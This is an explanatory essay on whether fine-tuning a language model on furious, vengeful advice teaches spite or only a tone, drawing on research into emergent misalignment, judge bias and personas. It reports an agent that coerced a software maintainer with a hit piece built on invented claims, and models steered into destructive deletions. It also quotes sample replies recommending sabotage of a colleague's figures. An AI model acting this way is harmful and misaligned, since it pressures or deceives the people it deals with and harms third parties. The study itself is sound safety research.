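# Does Fine-Tuning on Emotionally Charged Advice Make a Language Model Spiteful, or Only Change Its Style?

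## The question and the training behind it

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking tokens one after another. Developers adapt a finished model to a task with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which is further training on example prompts and replies. SFT makes the example replies more probable and usually does the same for similar replies to prompts outside the data, but nobody can predict exactly what will count as similar. That uncertainty matters more when the examples are unpleasant, as in emotionally charged advice, which answers someone's personal grievance with anger or contempt and may recommend revenge. A model trained on a few dozen such replies will write more of them, but whether it has also become more inclined to harm people is a separate question.

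In a constructed example, a user writes that a colleague presented the user's analysis to the director as his own, and asks what to do. The four possible replies below pair each of two tones with each of two recommendations.

| | Constructive | Vengeful |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "Show him your dated drafts and ask him to correct the record with the director. If he refuses, take the drafts to her yourself." | "Say nothing for now. Before his next talk, put a few wrong figures in the file he presents from, and let the director find them." |
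| Furious | "This is outrageous, I'm furious just reading it! Get every damn draft with a date on it and put them on the director's desk today!" | "What a pathetic little thief! Put wrong figures in the file for his next talk and watch the worm squirm while the director tears him apart!" |

The sabotage plan doesn't help the user get the credit back. It harms the colleague and exposes the user to some risk, so it looks like spite, a motive to make someone else worse off for its own sake.

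Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on fifty replies that are both furious and vengeful. The model may have learned to sound furious, in which case furious but constructive replies should also have become more probable. It may instead have learned to recommend sabotage, which should make calm sabotage plans more probable. It may also have learned to do both, but only when someone complains about a colleague, or it may have learned something that also affects how it acts when nobody has a grievance. We can't tell which from the fifty replies, because the furious tone and the vengeful advice always appear together in them.

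### How the training works

Each training example is a pair: a prompt x and a reply y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T. For every position in the reply, the model computes the probability of the token that actually comes next in the example, given the prompt and the reply so far. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's weights. Since the probability of a whole reply is the product of these token probabilities, L is the negative log-probability of the reply. The tokens of the prompt usually add nothing to it: the model learns to answer the grievance and not to write it.

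If the model gives "thief" a probability of 0.02 after "What a pathetic little", that token adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). Once the probability has risen to 0.5, it adds only 0.7. Each update computes the direction of weight change that would lower the average loss fastest on a small batch of pairs, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. At each position, the gradient pushes up the score of the example's token and pushes down the scores of all the others in proportion to their probabilities.

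A small amount of this training can change a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen 24 traits, including spitefulness, one at a time in three models. They used 50 example replies per trait, most of them written by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With batches of eight, one pass over 50 replies takes six or seven updates. For most traits, that was enough to change the two smaller models, which have nine billion weights each. The third model, with 120 billion, showed no measurable effect after one pass, so the researchers gave it three.

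Hunter and colleagues also left the original weights unchanged. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices. An adapter changes a d × k matrix W to W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. The study used rank 32, so an adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adds 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the roughly 16.8 million in the original matrix.

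The adapter's small size doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed only the model's tone or something deeper. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow harmful dataset. Such an adapter can only add one fixed vector to a layer's output, scaled up or down depending on the input. But a vector of this kind might just as well change only the model's tone.

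### What the loss leaves open

The loss has no term for anger, revenge or harm. It measures only how closely the model matches the words of the example replies, so any change to the weights that improves the match lowers the loss. Two fine-tuned versions of a model can therefore reach the same loss on the fifty replies and still behave differently on prompts outside the training data. If both were asked how to divide a bonus between two employees, one might split it as the original model would have, while the other might give one employee nothing.

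Which version training produces depends on what the model was like beforehand and on which changes lower the loss fastest. The Alignment Forum post *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* offers this as one possible reason why filtering the training replies may not remove an unwanted trait. Removing bad replies does not teach the model how to behave on other kinds of prompt. If the remaining examples don't settle that either, the model falls back on habits from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses very large amounts of text.

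The amount of text spent on tone also matters, because every token of a reply counts equally in the training loss. In the furious sabotage reply, ten of the 26 words state the plan and the rest are mostly contempt. Word counts are only a rough guide to what the model will learn, because improbable tokens produce larger updates, and for a polite assistant "wrong figures" may be about as improbable as "worm". Still, a dataset of long rants that end with a short plan gives the model more tone to imitate than a dataset of brisk instructions for revenge, even if a reader would call both vengeful.

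Constructing the examples carefully only partly separates the traits. Hunter and colleagues scored every example reply on the other traits in their study and had a model rewrite the questions that brought in unintended ones. They still list as a limitation that their replies never show one trait in isolation, because ordinary prose gives small cues about many kinds of behaviour at once. When training on one trait also changes a second, they cannot tell how much of that change comes from the model and how much from cues already in the examples.

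### Why a judge may score the anger

Hunter and colleagues used an LLM judge to score how spiteful the new replies were, because 3,683 test questions and 240 runs produced far more text than people could read and mark. Most studies of this kind use such a judge, which is another language model that receives the question, the reply and a written rubric, and returns a score. Their judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first rated from 0 to 100 whether a reply gave any evidence about the trait, and they discarded replies that scored below 50. It then rated the trait itself from 0 to 100. A model's propensity, meaning how strongly its replies show a trait on the test prompts, is an average based on these scores.

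Suppose a judge rates how spiteful each of the four replies about the stolen analysis is. Both sabotage plans should score high and both constructive replies low. A judge that reacts to wording might instead score both furious replies high and the calm sabotage plan low. A model that had learned only an angry style would then appear to have become spiteful.

A result about "spitefulness" is hard to interpret without the judge's rubric, which can raise or lower the score. The toxicity rubric in *CARE* (2026) tells the judge to focus on a comment's literal wording, and coarse language is enough for a 4 on its scale of 0 to 9. That is reasonable for detecting toxic language, but the "damn" in the constructive reply could raise its score, while nothing in the calm sabotage plan would do so. The judge prompt in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) lists frustration expressed without personal attacks as a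 safe category, so the judge would probably rate the furious constructive reply as safe.

Even a sensible instruction may not stop a judge from being swayed by tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested language-model judges on 150 maths and science questions, each with two answers that were both meant to be correct, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten each answer in several emotional tones, with instructions to keep the content and conclusion the same. One angry version opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then gives the same calculation. When the clearer answer was angry, the median judge among five 2026 models kept its original verdict in only 20% of cases, and the most consistent judge did so in 23%. When the less clear answer was angry, the median judge kept its verdict in 99% of cases.

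Some of these reversals may be sound judgment, because the two answers differed in little besides clarity and coherence, and a rant is less clear. Anger wasn't special either, as sad and fearful rewrites reversed nearly as many verdicts. The judges were also choosing the better of two answers, not scoring a trait. Still, the rewrites were supposed to change only the emotional wording, and most verdicts changed. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes tone bias as a judge confusing polite or emotional wording with quality, whereas the 2026 judges marked emotional answers down. Marking them down is more awkward for a study of spite, because a judge that rates an angry reply lower may also rate its intentions as worse.

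A much smaller cue can have a similar effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' toxicity labels with crowd raters' on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. This may be a concern for advice, which is full of "you", though the effect did not appear in the one set of chatbot dialogues tested.

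The usual safeguard is to check that judges agree. Hunter and colleagues had a second model rescore 1,200 replies, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the first judge's (between 0.69 and 0.95 for single traits). They only spot-checked agreement with people. A high correlation rules out careless scoring, but not mistakes that both judges share. In the tone test of Lukassen and colleagues, when one of the 2026 judges changed its verdict on a rewrite, another also changed its verdict in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first had not. Agreement with people isn't a guarantee either. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller can agree closely with human raters overall while its labels show a trend that the human labels do not contain.

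### Why the answer matters

If the training has changed only the model's tone, the result is a product defect. An advice service that calls people worms will lose customers, but anyone who reads a few transcripts can see the fault, and the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. A motive to harm would be harder to notice and could affect tasks other than giving advice. If the same model screened job applicants, assigned shifts or negotiated with a supplier, it could pick the option that leaves somebody worse off without writing anything angry. A filter for hostile language would miss those choices, as it would miss the calm sabotage plan.

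Training a model to change its tone can also change its other behaviour. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning a model to sound warm weakens its safety under adversarial prompts, and they cite earlier findings that it makes models less accurate and more sycophantic. A model can also learn to give harmful advice without training on angry examples. In an expert reaction for the Science Media Centre, *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, the computer scientist Andrew Lensen describes a model that was fine-tuned on insecure code and suggested hiring a hitman when asked about relationship difficulties. Nature Asia's summary of the same research notes that it remains unclear how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others.

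The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that works on reducing s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale from advanced AI), is the group most concerned with spite in particular. Its earlier experimental work dealt mainly with suffering that results from conflict between agents. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* adds motives for creating suffering outside of conflict, and so gives more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The charity argues that an AI with the wrong goals that is indifferent to people may destroy everything they value, but a powerful AI that wants them to suffer could bring about something worse. It acknowledges that this is speculative. It sees no single path to catastrophe as especially likely, and in *A case for model persona research* it calls the study of today's models "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble them.

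Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, give a further reason to study spite early. Agents tend to protect their own preferences, so a spiteful preference might last where a habit would not. They also suggest that training could produce spite if a model learns by imitating a person who often retaliates without gaining from it. A spiteful objective may predict that person's behavior well, so the training may select for it. SFT is this kind of imitation. Vengeful advice differs from their case, though, because the example replies urge someone else to retaliate, and a model could learn to give such advice without acquiring a spiteful objective itself.

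## What spite is and what it is mistaken for

Whether the sabotage plan in the stolen-analysis example shows spite depends on what the word means. Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. "Intrinsic" means that the agent wants the harm for its own sake. Because the motive need only exist under some conditions, the definition covers an agent that wants to frustrate everybody, but also one that wants to hurt only the members of a certain group or only those it believes have wronged it. According to Macé and colleagues, few people want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous.

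Other fields usually define spite as behaviour that harms the actor as well as the target. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) find this element in all the definitions they collect from biology, economics, psychoanalysis and law. They adopt this narrow definition because selfish, sadistic or merely aggressive people can also harm others, often without harming themselves.

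A person can meet one definition without meeting the other. A clerk who deliberately loses an applicant's file because he wants her to fail has a spiteful motive, but if nobody can catch him, he has given up nothing. A shopkeeper who spends £500 suing over a £50 theft leaves both himself and the thief worse off, but he may only want to deter the next thief. It seems best to treat the sacrifice as evidence of the motive, because someone who gives something up to cause harm, and can expect nothing from it later, probably wants the harm itself. For testing a model, spite can therefore be defined as wanting to make another worse off as an end in itself, and the evidence for it is that the model gives something up to do so with no further gain.

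### A price for harm

A simple utility function expresses the motive as a number:

U = x − b·y,

where x is the agent's own payoff, y is the other's payoff, and b is the weight the agent puts on the other doing badly. A purely selfish agent has b = 0, and a kind one has a negative b.

Suppose an agent can give up 6 points to remove 30 points from someone else. Doing so changes U by −6 + 30b, which is positive only if b exceeds 6/30, or 0.2. U would fall by 3 for an agent with b = 0.1, which should decline, and rise by 3 for an agent with b = 0.3, which should accept. More generally, giving up c to remove h raises U when b is greater than c/h. Marcus and colleagues give the example of preferring $4 for oneself and $1 for the other player to $5 each. That preference gives up $1 to remove $4, so it requires b above 0.25.

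A single choice gives only a bound on b. Someone who refuses to pay 6 to remove 30 might have a b of 0.19 or zero, and finding out which requires testing a range of prices. If the harm is free, anyone with a b above zero will choose it, so a free choice can't distinguish mild ill will from hatred.

The formula also shows why Macé and colleagues worry about spite in conflicts between powerful AI systems. If a fight destroys 10 units on each side, a selfish agent counts a loss of 10. An agent with b = 0.5 counts a loss of only 5, because it treats the other side's loss as a gain of 5, so it has less reason to settle.

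A fixed b is too simple for vengefulness, because a vengeful person's b might be zero towards most people and jump towards someone who has wronged them. The fifty vengeful replies all concern someone who has supposedly done wrong, so even a model that learned a real motive to harm from them might have no motive to harm an innocent person.

### Spite that began as a useful commitment

Macé and colleagues suggest that even intrinsic spite can arise because it benefits the person who has it. Suppose a bully can take 10 coins from a trader. Fighting back would cost the trader another 5 coins, recover nothing, and cost the bully 15. A trader who cares only about her own coins won't fight, and a bully who knows this will rob her. A trader whose b, the weight she puts on the bully's losses, is above 1/3 will fight, because she would pay 5 coins to make the bully lose 15. A bully who knows she will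 fight expects to lose 5 coins overall and leaves her alone.

The spiteful trader ends up richer, so evolution or a training process that rewards wealth may favour her. This advantage explains only how she came to have the preference. She isn't calculating it when she fights, and she will also fight a stranger who has never heard of her and will never return, even though she gains nothing by it.

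People seem to behave somewhat like this. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people don't consciously weigh deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Training could exaggerate this tendency. If agents cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single betrayal forever, no one betrays and no one is punished, so nothing in training corrects the punishment's harshness.

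During SFT on advice, the model faces no opponents who could learn to fear it, so it can't gain from a reputation for spite as the trader does. It could still learn the motive by imitating text by people whose vengefulness began as a deterrent.

### Motives that look like spite

| | Present without spite | Spite without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | A father screams at a driver who nearly hit his child. He wants the driver to slow down. | A tenant calmly pays an extra month's rent so that someone he dislikes can't have the flat. |
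| Revenge | A trader drops a supplier who cheated her, so that other suppliers will think twice. | A driver dawdles in a parking space because a stranger is waiting for it. |
| Punitiveness | A judge passes long sentences because she thinks they prevent crime, and is glad when a prisoner does well. | An employee takes on extra work so that a blameless co-worker must do extra work too. |
| Envy | A man aches over a friend's promotion and asks her how she got it. | A landlord spends money to ruin a tenant who has far less than he does. |
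| Sadism | A man enjoys videos of strangers getting hurt, but would give up nothing to cause it. | A woman burns her savings so that her brother will inherit nothing, and takes no pleasure in it. |
| Competitiveness | A chess player fights for every half-point and wishes her opponent well afterwards. | A retired man risks a fine to keep his neighbour awake, with nothing to win. |

Real cases are rarely this clear, and anger in particular often comes with spite. Marcus and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Pillutla and Murnighan in which a player was offered $1 or $2 and could reject it, leaving the proposer with nothing. In one condition, the player knew that the proposer had $20 to divide, would still get $1 after rejecting, and believed that the proposer knew this. More than a third of these players rejected $2. They gave up $1 to cost the proposer $18, which requires a b of only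 about 0.06. Anger predicted rejection better than a sense of unfairness did. But most anger ends in a complaint or a slammed door, so this result doesn't show that an angry tone is a good sign of spite.

Revenge and punishment are harder to separate from spite because they sometimes include it. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish punishment from spite by motive. A punisher harms the target to change what it does next, whereas a spiteful agent harms the target for the sake of the harm itself. They cite two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen it, which looks like punishment. Capuchins removed the food when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues call that spite, although envy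 would produce the same pattern.

Some people want a wrongdoer to suffer because he deserves it, with no thought of deterrence. Macé and colleagues count this as spite, though many people would call it justice. One could at least test whether the motive is intrinsic by making the penalty secret and useless, and seeing whether the person would still pay to impose it. Hunter and colleagues sensibly treat spitefulness and punitiveness as separate traits, but an LLM judge can score them separately only if the test questions include harm to people who have done nothing wrong.

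Competitiveness can produce exactly the same choices as spite. Suppose an agent cares about its own payoff and also, with weight k, about its lead over the other player:

U = x + k(x − y) = (1 + k)x − k·y.

Dividing the agent's objective by 1 + k doesn't change its choices and gives x − [k/(1 + k)]·y, which is the spite formula with b = k/(1 + k). An agent with k = 0.25 therefore makes the same choices as a spiteful agent with b = 0.2, so we can't tell them apart from their point totals. A test would have to remove the contest, for instance by letting the agent harm someone whose payoff it has no reason to compare with its own.

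Envy is easier to rule out with points, because it depends on the other person having more. Somebody with 50 points who gives up 6 to cut another person from 40 to 10 can't be acting from envy. In surveys, though, more spiteful people also tend to be more envious. *Spitefulness and envy* (Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues, 2025) links spitefulness especially to malicious envy, and suggests that a self-centred view of fairness partly explains the connection.

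### Spite measured in people

Marcus and colleagues wrote 31 statements about harming someone to one's own detriment, and kept the 17 that best distinguished more spiteful respondents from less spiteful ones. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one, the respondent would take a punch if someone they disliked would receive two. In another, they would turn their music up after a neighbour complained, even at the risk of a fine. The researchers gave the scale to 946 students and 297 adults recruited online, and answers to the items correlated strongly enough to treat spitefulness as a single trait.

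The scale blurs some of the distinctions in the table. Two of the 17 items are about people who deserve punishment, so a punitive respondent with no other ill will would score points on them. Another is about enjoying the failure of people one dislikes, which involves no harmful act. The scores are also based on people's own accounts of what they would do.

Spitefulness correlated with several of the so-called dark traits, most strongly with callousness, a part of psychopathy (0.65 among students and 0.71 among the other adults). Machiavellianism, a manipulative and cynical outlook, came next at 0.47 and 0.40. Narcissism was less closely related, and its leadership component hardly at all (0.11 and 0.06). Aggression correlated with spitefulness at 0.52 and 0.58, so the two share roughly a third of their variance. Hunter and colleagues found that, in language models, spitefulness followed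 from other dark traits more than it led to them.

Among the students, spitefulness correlated at only 0.22 with an erratic, thrill-seeking lifestyle and close to zero with neuroticism. Marcus and colleagues take the weaker link with impulsive traits as a sign that spiteful acts are usually deliberate. If that is right, a spiteful person need not sound furious, and a ranting reply is a poor example of how one behaves.

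Observing choices in a laboratory avoids the problem of self-report. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) had 48 students each take part in 16 auctions. After a first round of bids, everyone learned the highest bid and then bid again. The winner paid the second-highest final bid. The losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so students often did not want to win. If the highest bid was 100, a student who had bid 40 could raise their own bid to 99 and make the winner pay more, with no risk of winning. Kimbrough and Reiss scored each increase as a share of the largest safe increase. Nearly 70% of the scores were either zero or the maximum. Of the 45 students who had a chance to do this, six never did and five did the most harm they could every time.

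The utility formula predicts something similar to this apparent division between spiteful people and everyone else, because an agent with any b above zero, however small, should do as much harm as possible when harm is free. The experiment can therefore show the sign of b but not its size. By the strict definition it didn't measure spite, because the students gave up nothing. The evidence that individuals are consistent is also weaker than it sounds. Kimbrough and Reiss classed 73% of students as consistent because their scores showed no significant trend over the auctions. A student who switched at random between zero and the maximum could pass that test.

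Watson and colleagues got very different results in an experiment that added a price and a kind option. They let 346 online participants spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. Removing points was worth it only for participants with a b above 1/3. Just 8.4% did so, while 25% left the score alone and 66% spent points to raise it. Even 8.4% may be too high, because of the 16 participants who removed points and later answered a question about what they had done, only nine said they had lowered the score. The experiment differed from the auctions in too many ways to show whether the price or the kind option explains the result. But a test that offers only harm or inaction may well make its subjects look more spiteful than they are.

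### What could show spite in a model

When a model advises a user to put wrong figures in a colleague's file, the user risks losing their job but the model gives up nothing. The slightest ill will would therefore be enough to produce the advice, but so would taking the user's side, copying the example replies, or giving an angry person what they seem to want. People also give advice they wouldn't act on. For example, a friend who says "slash his tyres" over a drink usually wouldn't do it. Conversely, a model that always advises forgiveness might still pick a harmful option when it makes the choice itself.

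So recommending revenge isn't by itself evidence of spite, and a better test needs a choice that has a cost to the model. A model has no salary or body, but anything it reliably avoids losing when nobody else is affected could count as a cost. If it is offered 10 points or 4 and takes the 10 almost every time, whatever the wording or order, then giving up 6 points is a cost in the formula's sense, whether or not the model has feelings. Losing progress on an assigned task could also count, as when an agent whose job is to buy parts cheaply pays more in order to ruin a supplier.

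Spite also requires that the actor's loss bring no hidden benefit. In a repeated game, harming an opponent may be deterrence, and a model playing a villain may just be doing what the user asked. A sense of fairness can also make someone willing to accept a loss to harm another. This may happen in the task used in *Outraged AI* (2025), where a player can give up as many as 9 of 10 points to wipe out the earnings of someone who has divided 30 points with another person.

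Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) show in *The Pain Axis* why we can't assume that a model's greatest possible sacrifice is losing its own weights. They found a direction in models' internal activations that separates sentences about pain from other sentences, and added it to Qwen 2.5 models while the models chose between buttons. Depending on the set-up, these models and fine-tuned versions of them pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% for unaltered models. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return. When the largest model tested this way had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time.

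Doing harm for no reward is one sign of spite. But models that will also delete themselves aren't treating their own deletion as much of a loss, and they don't seem to single out others for harm. Tagliabue and colleagues think the added direction mostly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm, which explains the behavior better than a wish to hurt anyone.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

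In February 2026, a software agent called "MJ Rathbun" publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, after he closed its proposed code change. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act on a computer with little supervision. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent responded to the rejection with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice (Willison, 2026).

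Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, attributed his decision to ego and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back". It later apologised.

Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) likewise describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. If so, the harm was a means to an end, so it wasn't spite. The details mostly fit this interpretation. The agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, and it linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected change, where Shambaugh would see it.

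Much of the post was about Shambaugh's character, though, and insulting a reviewer is a poor way to change his mind. I think this is only weak evidence that the agent wanted to hurt him. It may have been trying to pressure him and done it badly. Speculation about the target's insecurities is also normal in an online call-out, and the agent may simply have written a typical one. The agent's anonymous operator later revealed, in details Shambaugh published in a follow-up post, that the agent had been told to blog frequently about its work and that its personality file included the instruction "Don't stand down".

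We don't know for certain that the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it did, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the post or prompted it by hand. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so we can't tie the post to any one of them.

There is also no sign that the agent sacrificed anything to attack Shambaugh. The backlash came afterwards, and no available record shows that the agent expected it or would have minded. After the apology, it published no further attacks and kept proposing code changes to other projects, which fits an agent that wanted its code accepted better than one that wanted Shambaugh to suffer. The attack seems better explained as pressure, or an imitation of it. The case for spite would be much stronger if the agent had known that nobody could reopen the request and had given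 up its next contribution to publish the attack.

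## What a model could learn from vengeful advice

Training on the fifty furious and vengeful replies could have changed the model in at least five ways. Each would lead to different behavior outside the training data.

### Five candidates

The model may have learned wording and tone, such as insults, swearing and exclamation marks. It would then sound angry whatever it recommended. If someone asked how to descale a kettle, it would give correct instructions, but rudely.

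The model may instead have learned a genre, a kind of text with its own expected tone and content. In advice columns, revenge stories and forum threads about cheating partners, writers often respond to a grievance with outrage and a plan. The model would then write this way only when a prompt fit the genre. It would answer the kettle question politely but respond with a rant to a user who mentioned the stolen analysis, even if she had already forgiven her colleague.

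The model could also learn a belief that users want their anger endorsed, in the limited sense that its replies depend on a guess about what the user wants to hear. The forgiving user shows no anger, so the model would help her make peace. The guess might extend to other feelings. The model might then advise a user panicking about falling share prices to sell everything today.

The model may also have taken on a vindictive persona. A persona is a set of traits that a model has learned to associate with one kind of speaker. The Center on Long-Term Risk loosely defines it as a collection of correlated propensities. The traits of a vindictive persona would include holding grudges and enjoying other people's failures, and they would show even in conversations unrelated to a grievance, such as when a user asks the model for its opinion of a film.

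The last candidate is a disposition to harm, a tendency to choose what leaves others worse off across situations that differ in topic, format and role. This disposition may not show in the model's tone. If a manager asked for two numbers that divide a bonus between two people, a model with this disposition would shortchange one of them without expressing any contempt.

| What the model learned | "How do I descale a kettle?" | "Help me write a friendly note to the colleague I've forgiven." | "Split £1,000 between two equally good employees. Reply with two numbers." |
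|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Correct steps, rudely put | A friendly plan in furious words | 500, 500 |
| Genre of heated advice | Correct steps, politely put | A rant and a plan for revenge | 500, 500 |
| Belief that users want their anger endorsed | Correct steps, politely put | A friendly note | 500, 500 |
| Vindictive persona | A sneer, perhaps with bad advice | Pressure to get even after all | Perhaps uneven |
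| Disposition to harm | Polite steps, perhaps one that damages the kettle | A polite note with something in it that will hurt him | 900, 100 |

Real results would be less clear-cut than the table, because fine-tuning usually changes how often a model does something, not whether it ever does it. Even the 900–100 split wouldn't prove spite, because it requires no sacrifice from the model.

Several of these could be true at once. An angry tone can accompany any of the others, and a persona thorough enough to affect the bonus would amount to a disposition to harm. A model could also have that disposition without the persona, by being courteous to everyone but quietly unfair. The belief about users is also compatible with the rest, but it would explain the vengeful advice without ill will, so evidence for it weakens the case for spite. The candidates conflict mainly over scope, because a model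 can't rant only about grievances and also rant about unrelated topics such as kettles. Even that may be a matter of degree, since a model could be hostile in most replies to grievances, some replies about work and almost none about recipes.

### The argument that training teaches a trait

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version of the argument that training on vengeful advice changes a model's persona as well as its style. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they say the idea is older than their post.

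During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. To do this well, it needs some estimate of who is writing. The blog post *LLMs roleplay characters* illustrates this with half a skincare review, a fan's rambling theory about the Lord of the Rings films and a memo about a board meeting. Anyone continuing these would picture a different author for each. Traits that go together in people also go together in their writing, so a model that predicts text well will have learned, for example, that someone who mocks a stranger's spelling is more likely to gloat over the stranger's bad luck. There is evidence that this knowledge survives later training. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits form early in pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant still changes how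 strongly it expresses those traits.

The next premise is that a training example is evidence about the speaker. Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Someone who answers a complaint about stolen work with a plan to sabotage the thief's next talk is probably not patient or conciliatory.

*The Persona Selection Model* formally describes a pretrained model as having many hypotheses about the Assistant, the character whose turns it writes in a chat. Training on a reply is supposed to treat it as evidence, giving more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to those that predicted the opposite.

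The conclusion follows if the model also picks up the favoured speakers' other traits. A vindictive person is vindictive not only when giving advice, so a model that writes as one should also be harsher about a late delivery or a rival's job application. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The bird names are connected to that number only because the people who used them lived when there were 38 states.

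They also point out that context can change what a model learns. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful, but the effect disappears if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Writing it is then a sign of obedience rather than malice. They compare the model to a child, who learns one thing from being praised for bullying and another from being praised for playing a bully in the school play. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the argument with its finding that giving a model an explicit character produced stronger and more transferable misbehaviour than training it on incorrect answers. However, its evidence about the mechanism inside the model is only correlational.

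Marks and colleagues claim less than their critics sometimes assume. The conversation so far can still shift which version of the Assistant the model writes, so they don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, or that it explains everything an AI system does. They discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning simply is an update on evidence, and think it goes somewhat too far.

A related hypothesis in *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* is that a fine-tuned model generalises from its training examples roughly as the pretrained model would if the same examples were in its prompt. The post calls this the likely mechanism behind many surprising results, but it has not yet been properly tested. The post lists it as a project to carry out and reports only encouraging early results from toy models.

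Even if every premise is true, the argument leaves a gap for vengeful advice, because the character who would write the fifty replies need not be vindictive. A columnist known for savagery could have written them, or a friend who rages on somebody's behalf but doesn't expect anyone to touch the presentation file. These are also personas, and their traits differ from a vindictive character's.

### A worked example with two suspects

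Bayes' rule shows why the fifty replies may do little to close that gap. The weight of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its earlier weight multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The following example has three possible speakers, and all the numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Weight before training | Chance of a furious, vengeful reply to a grievance | Weight after 1 reply | After 3 replies | After 50 replies |
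|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adviser | 96% | 1% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Vindictive person | 1% | 50% | 17% | 26% | 48% |
| Writer of dramatic advice | 3% | 49% | 50% | 74% | 52% |

After one reply, for instance, the vindictive person's share is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, out of a total of 0.0293 for all three speakers, which is 17%. Three replies all but eliminate the ordinary adviser. Fifty replies leave the other two nearly level:

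odds of vindictive person to dramatic writer = (0.01 / 0.03) × (0.50 / 0.49)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33 × 2.75 ≈ 0.92.

The letters could therefore show almost conclusively that the model should write furious, vengeful replies, without showing whether their author means them. The odds also depend heavily on a difference that nobody could measure. Swapping the 50% and the 49% would give the vindictive person a probability of 11%. More letters of the same kind would only compound that tiny difference.

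Training data can help distinguish the vindictive person from the dramatic writer if it includes situations where they behave differently. Suppose a manager asks the speaker to draw up next week's shifts, and nobody has done anything wrong. The vindictive person gives one blameless employee all the night shifts 20% of the time, and the dramatic writer does so 2% of the time, perhaps by mistake. Adding one such rota to the training data multiplies the odds that the speaker is vindictive by ten, raising the probability from 48% to 90%. Fair rotas are weaker evidence, because both speakers usually produce them. Starting from 48%, it would take ten fair rotas to lower the probability to 11%. A calm sabotage plan could also help distinguish the two, if dramatic writers seldom write calmly.

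The prompts matter as much as the replies. If each of the fifty users had asked for the most savage answer possible, an ordinary adviser might also have written one 49% of the time. The vindictive person's weight would then rise only from 1% to 2.7%.

Real training differs from the example in several ways. Somebody who updates on evidence learns nothing new from rereading the same fifty letters, but Hunter and colleagues had to repeat the examples before their largest model changed measurably. Developers also choose the size of each weight update, whereas Bayes' rule determines how much each piece of evidence should change the probabilities. The calculation treats the replies as independent, though a single source may have written nearly all of them.

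That last point applies to the study by Hunter and colleagues, in which another language model wrote most of the replies from prompts designed to bring out each trait. For those replies, the correct answer to "who would write this?" was an assistant playing a part on request. It is unknown whether a model can detect that from the text, but it makes the dramatic writer more than hypothetical.

### The argument that training teaches a tone

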